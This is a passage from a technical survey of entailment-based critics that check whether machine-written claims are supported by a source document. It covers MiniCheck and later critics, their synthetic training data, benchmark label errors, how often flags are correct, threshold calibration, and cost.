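*MiniCheck* identifies two such skills. A critic must check every fact in a sentence and combine evidence from several places in the document, as with the Leeds clinic's 400 patients. *MiniCheck* also argues against imitating particular types of error, since newer language models make different mistakes from older ones. Its main training method therefore keeps the claim unchanged and alters the document.

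This method starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia and generates documents for them. Suppose one claim is "The Harwick museum reopened in 2021 and charges no entry fee."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, that the museum reopened in 2021 and that it charges no entry fee.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together. For the reopening, these might be "The museum closed for repairs in 2019" and "It reopened two years after closing." For the entry fee, they might be "The museum belongs to the county heritage trust" and "None of the trust's museums charge for entry."
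3. GPT-4 writes a short document that conveys all four sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document from only three of the sentences. If the sentence about the trust's prices is missing, readers learn who owns the museum but not whether they must pay. This document no longer supports the claim.
5. The method pairs each document with the whole claim and with each fact on its own.

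The table shows the labels for three of the documents.

| Document | Reopened in 2021 | Charges no entry fee | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | supported | supported | supported |
| Without the closing year | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| Without the trust's prices | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

Any one of the four sentences can be left out, so this claim can produce five documents and up to 15 labelled pairs. Each version of the claim appears with both labels, so the model can't work out the right answer from the wording alone. It has to read the document and check both facts, because a document that fully supports one may not contain enough information about the other.

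Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support for a fact. Before a document from step 4 is kept, GPT-4 checks whether the fact still follows from the other sentence in its pair and the claim's remaining facts. This check rejected 53% of these documents. GPT-4 compares the fact with these short statements instead of the whole document because it judges short texts more reliably.

Documents written this way are artificial, so a second method starts from about 300 real news articles and generates claims from them. It cuts each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. The method then deletes each part's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary are still supported. It also pairs each summary with the other two parts of the article. These pairs are difficult cases because news articles often repeat the same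 information in different words.

The two methods each supplied 7,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, choosing ones that had fooled the models used to build that dataset. Adding more ANLI data did not help. They trained the model on the examples from real news articles last, which worked better than mixing all the examples together, perhaps because it readjusted the model to natural documents.

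Many of the labels are wrong. Three of the researchers checked 80 synthetic examples by hand and agreed with the automatic label on 80% of those from the first method and 78% of those from the second. Individual researchers matched the group's final consensus 85% and 88% of the time, respectively, so part of the disagreement with the automatic labels comes from cases that are hard to judge.

The largest of the original MiniCheck models, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much. The same MiniCheck model scored 59.9% when trained on only the ANLI examples, so the synthetic data appears to add almost 15 points.

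However, more than half of that gain comes from scores that better suit the fixed threshold of 0.5 used for all these figures. With the best threshold for each dataset, the model trained only on ANLI rises to 69.1% and the full model to 75.1%, which reduces the difference to 6 points. The synthetic data therefore improves the ranking of claims somewhat, and it also makes the scores usable by teams that have no labelled data for setting a threshold.

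The careful construction seems necessary. The researchers also tried simpler prompts that asked GPT-4 to write supporting and non-supporting documents directly, or to add errors to correct summaries. Models trained on these examples did poorly on test cases that required combining sentences, and one did worse than chance. Training on the 14,000 carefully constructed examples raised AlignScore from 70.4% to 72.7%, although they amount to less than 0.3% of the data it had already been trained on.

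A later MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the earlier one. According to *FaithLens*, its synthetic training data came from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, and its training set of 35,000 examples is private. *FaithLens* compares critics on twelve datasets by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The 7B model scored 80.7, compared with 75.6 for AlignScore and 76.1 for GPT-4o. These scores can't be compared directly with the balanced accuracies above, because the measure and the test data differ.

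The 7B MiniCheck model is still useful in 2026, but it does not work well on every task. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) tests a method that needs no labelled examples and uses a 14-billion-parameter language model to estimate how much each sentence depends on the source. A MiniCheck model that read the full source was more accurate and needed about one twenty-fifth of the computation. But *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system that checks statements in peer reviews against the papers under review, performed worse when its developers replaced their usual verifier with the 7B MiniCheck. MiniCheck gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of the statements that did not allege an omission, compared with 11.2% for the usual verifier. Reviewers' remarks probably differ too much from the claims in MiniCheck's training data.

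### Critics that explain before they decide

MiniCheck returns only a score, so whoever revises the text still has to find out what is wrong with a flagged sentence. Several newer critics write an explanation before giving a verdict. They are usually language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which can write a paragraph as well as choose a label.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a critic called FenCE to give feedback to a writing model. They started with public datasets in which people had labelled machine-written claims as supported, contradictory or unverified. The datasets did not explain the labels, so they asked Llama 3 70B to write a critique of each claim followed by a label, and kept the critique only if its label matched the human one. They also used a search engine, Wikipedia and a knowledge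 graph to find more documents about each claim, and kept those that led to the same label as the original source. They checked 45 examples by hand and found that 96% of the critiques and 98% of the added documents were accurate.

FenCE began as Llama 3 8B, which scored 66.4% on LLM-AggreFact before training. Training on the human labels alone raised the score to 71.8%. Adding critiques raised it to 73.7%, and adding documents raised it to 74.7%. MiniCheck, which has only 770 million parameters and was trained on well-designed examples, has the same score, so explanations did not make FenCE a better judge than this much smaller model.

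The critiques may not account for the whole 1.9-point gain. Xie and colleagues noticed that some claims in the original data were labeled "factual" although the source supported only part of them. Llama 3 70B often labeled such claims differently, and they filtered out the examples where it did. On a dataset with many partly supported claims, training on the unfiltered labels lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 64.6%, while training on the filtered examples with critiques raised it to 71.7%. Filtering alone would probably have produced some of that improvement.

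*FaithLens* supports the same conclusion. It used DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, to explain and label 52,000 public training examples, then discarded those that the model labelled wrongly or whose explanations did not make the correct label more likely. It also dropped any example that, when shown to a model as a demonstration, did not help it with at least half of a varied set of other examples, which left 28,000. It then trained its critic with reinforcement learning, in which the critic produces several answers and training favours those with the highest reward. An answer earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation enabled a Llama 3.1 8B model not trained for this task to reach the correct verdict as well.

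FaithLens, the finished 8B critic, reached a macro-F1 of 86.4 on the twelve datasets, about the same as the 86.1 of GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. Checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens's score fell to 81.2 without the filtering and 82.6 without reinforcement learning, but only to 85.7 without the reward for good explanations. That reward mainly improves the explanations themselves, which help readers understand why a sentence was flagged.

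*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) also trains its model to identify the type of error. For each sentence in a text, the model learns to quote the evidence, identify which of six types of error the sentence contains, if any, justify its answer and write a corrected sentence. The types include wrong names, wrong circumstances, confused references and information from outside the source.

To produce the training data, Bai and colleagues had language models write a faithful text about each document and find the sentences that supported it. A model then introduced one error, following one of nine strategies, and recorded what it had changed and why. Some strategies resemble FactCC's swaps, but others are subtler. One turns "The company forecast growth" into "The company grew", and another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Others merge two sentences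 under the wrong subject or reverse cause and effect. The training set has 15,660 examples, with nine flawed versions and one sound version of each text.

On 519 manually verified test texts, the two versions of InFi-Check identified the type of error, or the absence of one, with balanced accuracies of 90.9% and 92.3%. The best general model, GPT-4o with one example in its prompt, scored 64.7%. But InFi-Check had trained on thousands of texts produced by the same procedure as the test texts, whereas GPT-4o had seen only one example. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, introduced the errors, InFi-Check's accuracy fell to about 81%, though the best general model scored only 45%.

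Results on other researchers' data are closer. On FRANK, a set of summaries that people labelled using similar error types, InFi-Check scored about 77%, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 with one example. On six datasets that ask only whether a claim has support, the version of InFi-Check trained from Qwen3 8B reached a macro-F1 of 83.7, against 81.4 for MiniCheck and 85.9 for GPT-5. The version trained the same way from Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5, below both MiniCheck and AlignScore. The 6.2-point gap between the two versions is larger than the better version's 2.3-point lead over MiniCheck.

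*MiniCheck* advises against training a critic on named types of error, and these results don't settle whether that advice is right. Bai and colleagues retrained the Qwen version on the same texts with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error", and it did much worse on the six outside datasets. This suggests that naming the type helps when the training texts are the same. Their list of types draws on an earlier study, where it covered about 99% of the errors in 2,250 summaries, but language models may come to make errors that fit none of them.

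Writing an analysis also helped InFi-Check find the right type. The Llama version's accuracy on the 519 texts fell from 90.9% to 69.9% without quoted evidence, and to 75.0% without written justifications and corrections. When trained to output only the type, it scored 20.6%, barely above the untrained model's 17.7%. Deciding whether a claim has support is easier, and MiniCheck shows that a small model can do it well without writing an analysis.

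Writing explanations takes time and money. InFi-Check took over half a minute per text, and checking all 519 texts cost about $4, compared with $24 for GPT-5. Checking one text with InFi-Check cost roughly 400 times as much as checking one claim with MiniCheck, though each text contains several sentences. It may be sensible to check everything with a small critic and request explanations only for what it flags.

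### Missing evidence and real errors

Another problem is that a critic built from a large language model may know whether a claim is true without looking at the source. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked models to judge a claim and cite their evidence, then deleted the cited sentences and asked again. On FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B kept more than half of its original accuracy after the deletion. Once it had ordinary training on claims and evidence, it kept 89% even after four rounds of deletion. These answers match the facts, but they count as errors for a critic of faithfulness because the remaining text no longer supports or refutes the claim.

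The REAL training method resembles MiniCheck's. The model sees each claim once with the full document and once without the relevant sentences, and the correct answer in the second case is "not enough information". Because the original annotators had often marked only some of the relevant sentences, three language models first voted on which others to remove. After this training, the model kept only about 1% of its accuracy when the evidence was removed. The contrast with ordinary training is partly a result of the set-up, because the ordinary training data contained no claims with insufficient evidence, so the model never learned to abstain. A model can learn this from MNLI's neutral pairs.

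REAL can make a critic too cautious. When given the full evidence, critics trained with REAL scored within about a percentage point of ordinarily trained ones on three of the four test sets, but on claims about climate change accuracy fell from 84.5% to 74.9%. Every claim in these tests has enough evidence for a verdict, so a model that abstains more often loses accuracy. Deng and colleagues tested REAL on fact-checking datasets, not machine-written reports, so the size of this effect on generated text is still unknown.

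Training data in which almost every answer contains an error can also make a critic too cautious, according to *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which trains a critic to label every token of an answer after reading the whole source. The paper recommends examples whose error rate and style match those of the system the critic will check. Specialist subjects may need their own examples too. For *Med-V1* (2026), a small critic for biomedical claims, GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million research articles, one that the article supports and one that it refutes. The prompts discouraged creating refuted claims by just adding "not", a shortcut that FactCC had used.

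Some teams have gone back to training on real errors now that larger labelled collections exist. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trains Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. On 2,700 test answers from the same collection, the critic flagged 916, of which 740 contained an error, a precision of 80.8%. Recall was 78.5%. Both figures come from the best of five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

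## How accurate are entailment critics, and how often is a flag right?

In November 2026, the best critics reached a balanced accuracy of just under 80% on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that most of their developers report. At that accuracy, more than half of a critic's flags can still be wrong, because most claims in a typical generated text are supported, and even a low false-alarm rate on those claims produces many false flags.

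### What the benchmarks contain

TRUE (2022) gave eleven existing datasets the same yes-or-no labels, but used different rules to assign them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for two sets of news summaries. In SummEval, three experts rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and TRUE counts a summary as faithful only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, three experts judged each sentence, and the majority judgment is used. One expert's doubt is therefore enough to make a summary unfaithful in SummEval, but not in QAGS-C.

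All the texts in TRUE are older than ChatGPT. LLM-AggreFact, released with *MiniCheck* in 2024, has newer ones. Each of its items has a document, a claim and a human label. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper on a checker that Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, describes the test set as shown in the table. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of nimble-v4-max, the best published model at the time.

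| Dataset | Material | Claims | Unsupported | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries | 558 | 10% | 67.6% |
| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 78.6% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | dialogue summaries | 726 | 24% | 73.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | dialogue summaries | 772 | 19% | 82.4% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% | 87.1% |
| REVEAL | steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 89.0% |
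| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | chatbot answers | 1,566 | 76% | 80.2% |
| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.4% |
| LFQA | long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 89.0% |
| RAGTruth | retrieval-based answers and summaries | 16,371 | 8% | 90.5% |

The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the eleven results with equal weight. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so each one affects the final score 22 times as much as an unsupported claim in RAGTruth.

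Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck reached 74.7% in 2024, before *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced the addition of RAGTruth. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%. The ranking of the top models means little, because the six best published models are within two points of each other and Hobbs and Hinson put a 95% interval of about two points around their own system's score of 79.5%.

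### Errors in the labels

Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmarks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and from SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (claims that draw on several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (tables and other complex formats). They removed claims that nobody could check as worded, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims that nearly copied the document. Balancing the labels and removing duplicates left 1,749 examples.

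Four LLMs then judged every example. Two of the researchers examined the 344 cases in which at least one model's verdict differed from the human label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks. They found 159 ambiguous examples (9.1% of the total), 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 68 model errors. The models were therefore clearly wrong in about a fifth of the cases examined. Seo and colleagues warn that the percentages do not apply to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

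About 38% of the ambiguous examples depended on context, for instance where the document gave only part of a person's name. Another 30% had vague wording or more than one reading, 20% required background knowledge, and 10% involved numerical precision, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable way to report "1000.3". In one case, the models accepted a claim about the "Red Devils" because they recognized the name as a nickname for Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have rejected the claim.

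The ranking of critics changed when Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples from the test data. On the original data, the 7B MiniCheck came second of nine systems with a macro-F1 of 73.4, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ahead of OpenAI's o1. On the corrected data, MiniCheck's score rose to 81.2 but it fell to fifth place, while o1's score rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

The way the labels were corrected probably exaggerates this fall. Only labels that an LLM had disputed were reviewed, so corrections could only move labels towards an LLM's answer. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, but other LLMs are likely to make similar judgments. The same selection helps explain why o1 scored only 9.4 against the original labels on the ambiguous examples, while MiniCheck scored 30.9. A score as low as o1's means that it nearly always disagreed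 with the label, and the examples were in this group because some LLM had disagreed with their labels.

Atasoy and colleagues found similar problems in the older data. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and QAGS-C, and two adjudicators re-examined 141 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 55 of 63 SummEval cases and 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases. The adjudicators had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them. They initially disagreed with each other on 17% of the disputed SummEval summaries and 12% of the disputed QAGS-C summaries.

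The two studies correct the labels in opposite directions. Seo and colleagues' corrections reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 869 to 693, so some of the critics' apparent misses were correct verdicts. Atasoy and colleagues mostly found errors that the original annotators had overlooked, which means that some apparent false alarms were correct flags. So no single adjustment can convert a benchmark score into a critic's true accuracy.

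### Small critics and LLM judges

LLM judges do better when the prompt contains worked examples. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples and gave them to every LLM. All but one of the LLMs improved, and o1's score rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. Earlier comparisons that favoured small critics had usually given the LLMs only instructions.

MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require several steps of reasoning. It scored 82.0 on the examples from LLM-AggreFact, not far below the 85.4 of o1 with worked examples, but on CoverBench it scored only 59.3 to o1's 75.1. Better training data closed part of this gap. Seo and colleagues had an LLM extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it and answer the question from another article. Repeating this produced a chain of facts, from which the LLM wrote a claim that needed all the articles to support it. Removing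 an article or changing a detail made the claim unsupported. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on ANLI alone scored 81.1 overall. Adding 25,200 of these examples raised its overall score to 83.8 and its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

Newer small critics have caught up with leading general models on benchmarks like these. FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.2 on a test set that used the corrected data from Seo and colleagues. In 2026, several companies also released "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, decision models hold the top five places on LLM-AggreFact. The three whose size is public have 27 billion parameters each, so they are small only compared with the leading general models.

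*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims, 45 from each LLM-AggreFact dataset. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, which cost 187 times as much. With so few claims, the true difference in accuracy could be about five points either way.

Jev and Astra differed more in their errors than in their scores. Jev missed 23% of the unsupported claims, and its other published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 18% of the supported ones. Astra missed 14% and wrongly flagged 27%. Astra might do better with a different prompt, since it was instructed to output only a verdict and usually did no internal reasoning. Raising its reasoning effort under the same instructions added 0.3 points to its score.

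On unfamiliar kinds of text, a general LLM is the safer choice if there is no suitable training data. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, inserted errors into peer reviews of machine-learning papers. On whole reviews, four existing checkers, including NLI models, had an accuracy of 51% to 52%, barely better than guessing. On single sentences, the best of the four reached 64% and GPT-5.2 reached 80%. A model with only 3 billion parameters reached 85% after training on similar reviews. The existing checkers received only passages picked from the paper by a keyword search, so the search may explain some of their failures.

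Even an ordinary NLI model can beat a weaker LLM judge. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports tests of whether factuality scores fell as answers were altered more and more. An NLI model given sentences split by an LLM tracked the changes better than LLM judges did, but the proprietary model in that comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

### Larger models, more readings and more roles

Using more computation on each claim has brought modest gains at best. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing so on 300 claims from professional fact-checks. For each claim, every system received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

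| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, 9B model | 186 | 3,754 |
| One reading, 27B model of the same family | 156 | 3,824 |
| Five readings by the 9B model, majority vote | 196 | 18,678 |
| Several roles, 9B model in each | 164 | 17,244 |

In the multi-role procedure, two roles quote passages for or against the claim. A third, the auditor, judges each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to prove. A program then derives the verdict or abstains, and it abstained on almost half of the claims. Other assignments of models to the roles gave between 153 and 164 correct verdicts. The result depended mainly on which model was the auditor, and a larger auditor did not help.

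The 27B model did worse than the 9B model because it was stricter. In one claim, two named men were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence includes the crime and the sentence but not the names. The 9B model answered "supported", in agreement with the fact-checkers, while the 27B model answered "not enough information". When the 27B model decided, it was right slightly more often than the 9B model (81% against 75%). As a critic of faithfulness, it would have raised many false alarms, because it confirmed only 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the 9B model confirmed 72. The prompt may partly explain this, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed it with the 9B model. They also ran compressed versions of all the models with reasoning switched off.

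The vote of five got ten more claims right, a small improvement given that reordering the passages alone changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims.

Different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much a second opinion helps. The 27B model and a 31B model from another company were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of their 495 claims, three times as many as independent errors would produce. Some of these shared errors are probably correct verdicts on mislabeled claims. Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore combines three models from different providers. It scored 80.0% on a sample of 2,992 claims, and the best of the three alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

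### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flag is right depends on the critic and on how common unsupported claims are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a critic has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 unsupported claims and 95 of the 950 supported ones, so 40 of its 135 flags are right, or about 30%.

In general, if π is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

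πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π at 5% and recall at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.2% for half of the flags to be right.

The next table applies the formula to the average error rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured on their sample of 2,992 claims. Readers A and B are the decision models inside GauntletScore, and Reader C is a general LLM.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags right if 5% are unsupported | Flags right if 20% are unsupported |
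|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 78.7% | 67.8% | 10.5% | 25% | 62% |
| Reader B | 77.8% | 66.6% | 11.0% | 24% | 60% |
| Reader C | 79.6% | 79.5% | 20.3% | 17% | 49% |
| GauntletScore | 80.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 19% | 53% |

The two critics with the highest balanced accuracy have the least reliable flags. Balanced accuracy weights recall and the false-alarm rate equally, but when errors are rare, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate affects far more claims than a one-point change in recall.

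RAGTruth shows the same pattern with an error rate that was measured rather than assumed. Annotators found 7.8% of its claims unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims. That made about 1,150 right flags and 2,280 wrong ones, so only 34% of its flags were right. Reader A had a lower balanced accuracy on this dataset, but 48% of its flags were right. On REVEAL, where most claims are unsupported, 99% of GauntletScore's flags were right.

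The unit of checking matters for the same reason. The Llama 2 critic trained on RAGTruth judged whole answers, and 81% of its flags were right. Its recall of 78.5% and false-alarm rate of 10% are almost the same as in the worked example above, where only 30% of flags were right. The critic's flags were right more often because errors were more common in what it checked, with about 35% of the answers containing at least one. But a flag on a whole answer doesn't show which sentence is wrong, so someone still has to find it.

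Errors can be much rarer than 5%. Lin and colleagues had 1,161 genuine peer reviews annotated and found 20 errors. Their best critic caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the critic also flagged about 250 error-free reviews, so 7% of its flags were right.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of claims in a text. If the critic wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer of 20 claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one flag. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance is 88%. Reducing the chance of any flag to 10% would require the critic to wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 200. Real errors probably cluster in certain texts, such as those with an unusual style, so somewhat fewer texts would receive a flag and some would receive several.

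A flag that is right 30% of the time can still be useful. In the first example, 5% of all claims are unsupported, compared with 30% of the 135 flagged claims and 1.2% of the 865 unflagged ones. Someone who checks only the flagged claims finds four fifths of the unsupported ones with about an eighth of the work of checking everything. But automatically deleting every flagged claim would remove 95 sound claims along with 40 unsupported ones.

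### Thresholds and calibration

The best threshold for flagging a claim depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and the claim has probability p of being supported, then leaving the claim alone has an expected harm of (1 − p)M and flagging it has an expected harm of pF. Flagging is therefore better when p is below M / (M + F). This threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.9 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

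This rule works only if the support score is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7 are supported. Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev's scores were too low for the claims it was most likely to flag. Among claims to which it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. A user who took the scores literally would expect 95% of these flags to be right, but only 71% were.

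Calibration also depends on how common errors are. In that sample, 40% of the claims were unsupported. If only 5% were unsupported and the critic otherwise behaved the same, about 16% of these flags would be right, by Bayes' rule. A team should therefore calibrate on texts from its own system, with errors at their natural rate, rather than on a balanced benchmark.

An evaluation should test a threshold on different data from those used to choose it. A system built by Do Rosario and Atef passed claims to GPT-6 Astra when Jev was unsure. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the same 495 claims they used for scoring. Choosing the threshold on separate claims lowered that to 74.1% and nearly eliminated the system's apparent lead over Astra.

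A critic can also abstain when its score is neither high nor low. At its strictest setting, Jev gave a verdict on only 35% of the claims, and 97% of the claims it accepted were supported. The 65% without a verdict needed another check.

Many LLM judges return only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of the prompt can similarly trade missed errors for false flags. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven prompts with GPT-4o on responses that people had rated. With one prompt, GPT-4o missed 18% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 39% of the faithful ones. With another, it missed 98% and wrongly flagged 1%. Changing the prompt therefore calls for measuring the error rates again, as changing a threshold does.

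### The critics behind two leaderboards

Two public leaderboards rank language models by how faithful their responses are to a source, and both rely on automatic critics. FACTS Grounding, from Google, gives each model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a task such as answering a question or writing a summary. LLM judges decide whether the whole response is grounded in the document. They also disqualify evasive responses, since a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing.

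The first version used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which averages scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Using judges from different companies is meant to limit models' tendency to favour their own output.

Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 21% of which were unfaithful. Their figures imply that Gemini flagged 75 responses, 33 of them correctly (44%), and that GPT-5 flagged 115 responses, 46 of them correctly (40%). Accepting every response would have been more accurate (79%) than using either Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%). By the same figures, the judges rated an average of 70% of the responses as grounded, while people rated 79% as grounded. Such errors may be acceptable in a leaderboard if they affect all models about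 equally, but a low score for a single response is weak evidence that it is unfaithful.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval-augmented generation, runs a hallucination leaderboard with its own classifier, HHEM, as the critic. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, and a summary counts as hallucinated if its HHEM score is below 0.5. The leaderboard also reports how often each model declined to summarize, because refusals do not count against its hallucination rate.

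Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. These rates include HHEM's false alarms and leave out the hallucinations it misses. If HHEM wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, a perfect model would still have a measured hallucination rate of 5%. Small differences between good models may therefore reflect writing style as much as faithfulness.

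### Cost and accuracy

The price of checking varies far more than its accuracy. Do Rosario and Atef calculated that checking a thousand claims costs about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's o1 cost about 1,400 times as much as *FaithLens* on the same claims. Checking a single report of 20 claims costs only 18 cents, even with Astra. The price matters when a critic has to score millions of claims, as it may when it helps train another model. A million claims would cost about $48 with Jev and $8,930 with Astra.

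To save money, Do Rosario and Atef's combined system sent only the claims Jev was uncertain about to Astra, the more expensive model. It cost $2.92 per thousand claims and was about as accurate as Astra alone, but it missed 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14%. Sending Astra the same share of claims at random worked just as well, so Jev's uncertainty did not help identify which claims to send.

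When people read the flags, their time costs more than the computing, so a critic with fewer false alarms is worth more than a cheaper one. The annotators working with Seo and colleagues took about four minutes per example. At that pace, checking the 135 flags in the worked example would take nine hours, with more than six spent on false alarms. Those annotators had unusually hard cases, but even at one minute per flag, the false alarms would take over an hour and a half.

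## Which mistakes do entailment critics make, and why?

A critic's typical mistakes depend on the kind of claim it checks. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a critic with 1 billion parameters, ClaimTrace, to write out its reasoning before each verdict, then sorted its errors on three kinds of claim. On general claims from LLM-AggreFact, its most common errors were accepting a claim because the wording resembled the document's (5.3% of all examples) and failing to combine information from several sentences (4.6%). On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from overcaution, meaning it rejected a claim unless the document spelled out every part. Another 32.8% involved negation or time. On mathematical claims, 43.2% of its errors were in the arithmetic, 25.0% came from overcaution, and 22.7% came from failing to combine information.

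A larger model would avoid some of these mistakes, but studies of other critics have found the same types. The mistakes have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

### Shared words mistaken for support

Some NLI models accept a claim if all its words occur in the source. Given the source "The actor was paid by the judge", such a model accepts the claim "The actor paid the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a test set of thousands of similar pairs, and tried it on four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four did well on MNLI's own test data but answered "entailment" almost every time on HANS. Where word overlap gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT failed on every pair in which the claim swapped subject and object.

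The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples in which relying on word overlap gives the right label and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation signals a contradiction. Only the other 128 are left for it to learn from that the same words can mean something else in a different order.

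The hypotheses also contain clues to their labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Negation and vague wording were among the clues. A critic trained on such data can score well without fully checking the text against its source.

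Better training data has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the errors less severe, and *MiniCheck* trains its model on each claim paired with both supporting and non-supporting documents. But according to *PrefixNLI* (2025), surface similarity still accounted for a third of the cases in which a small entailment model wrongly found support.

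### Additions that nothing contradicts

A critic can also accept a detail that the source never mentions. For example, if a source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, a critic may accept a summary that correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu.

This example comes from a test in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), in which four large models from 2024 had to list every error in 1,265 news summaries. The researchers examined 150 missed errors from each model, and for all four the most common type was a true detail that was missing from the source. To find out why, annotators replaced the true details with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The source supported neither version, yet 88.1% of the false details were detected. The models had apparently missed the original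 details because they were true. A more knowledgeable critic may therefore miss more such additions, because it recognises more of them as true.

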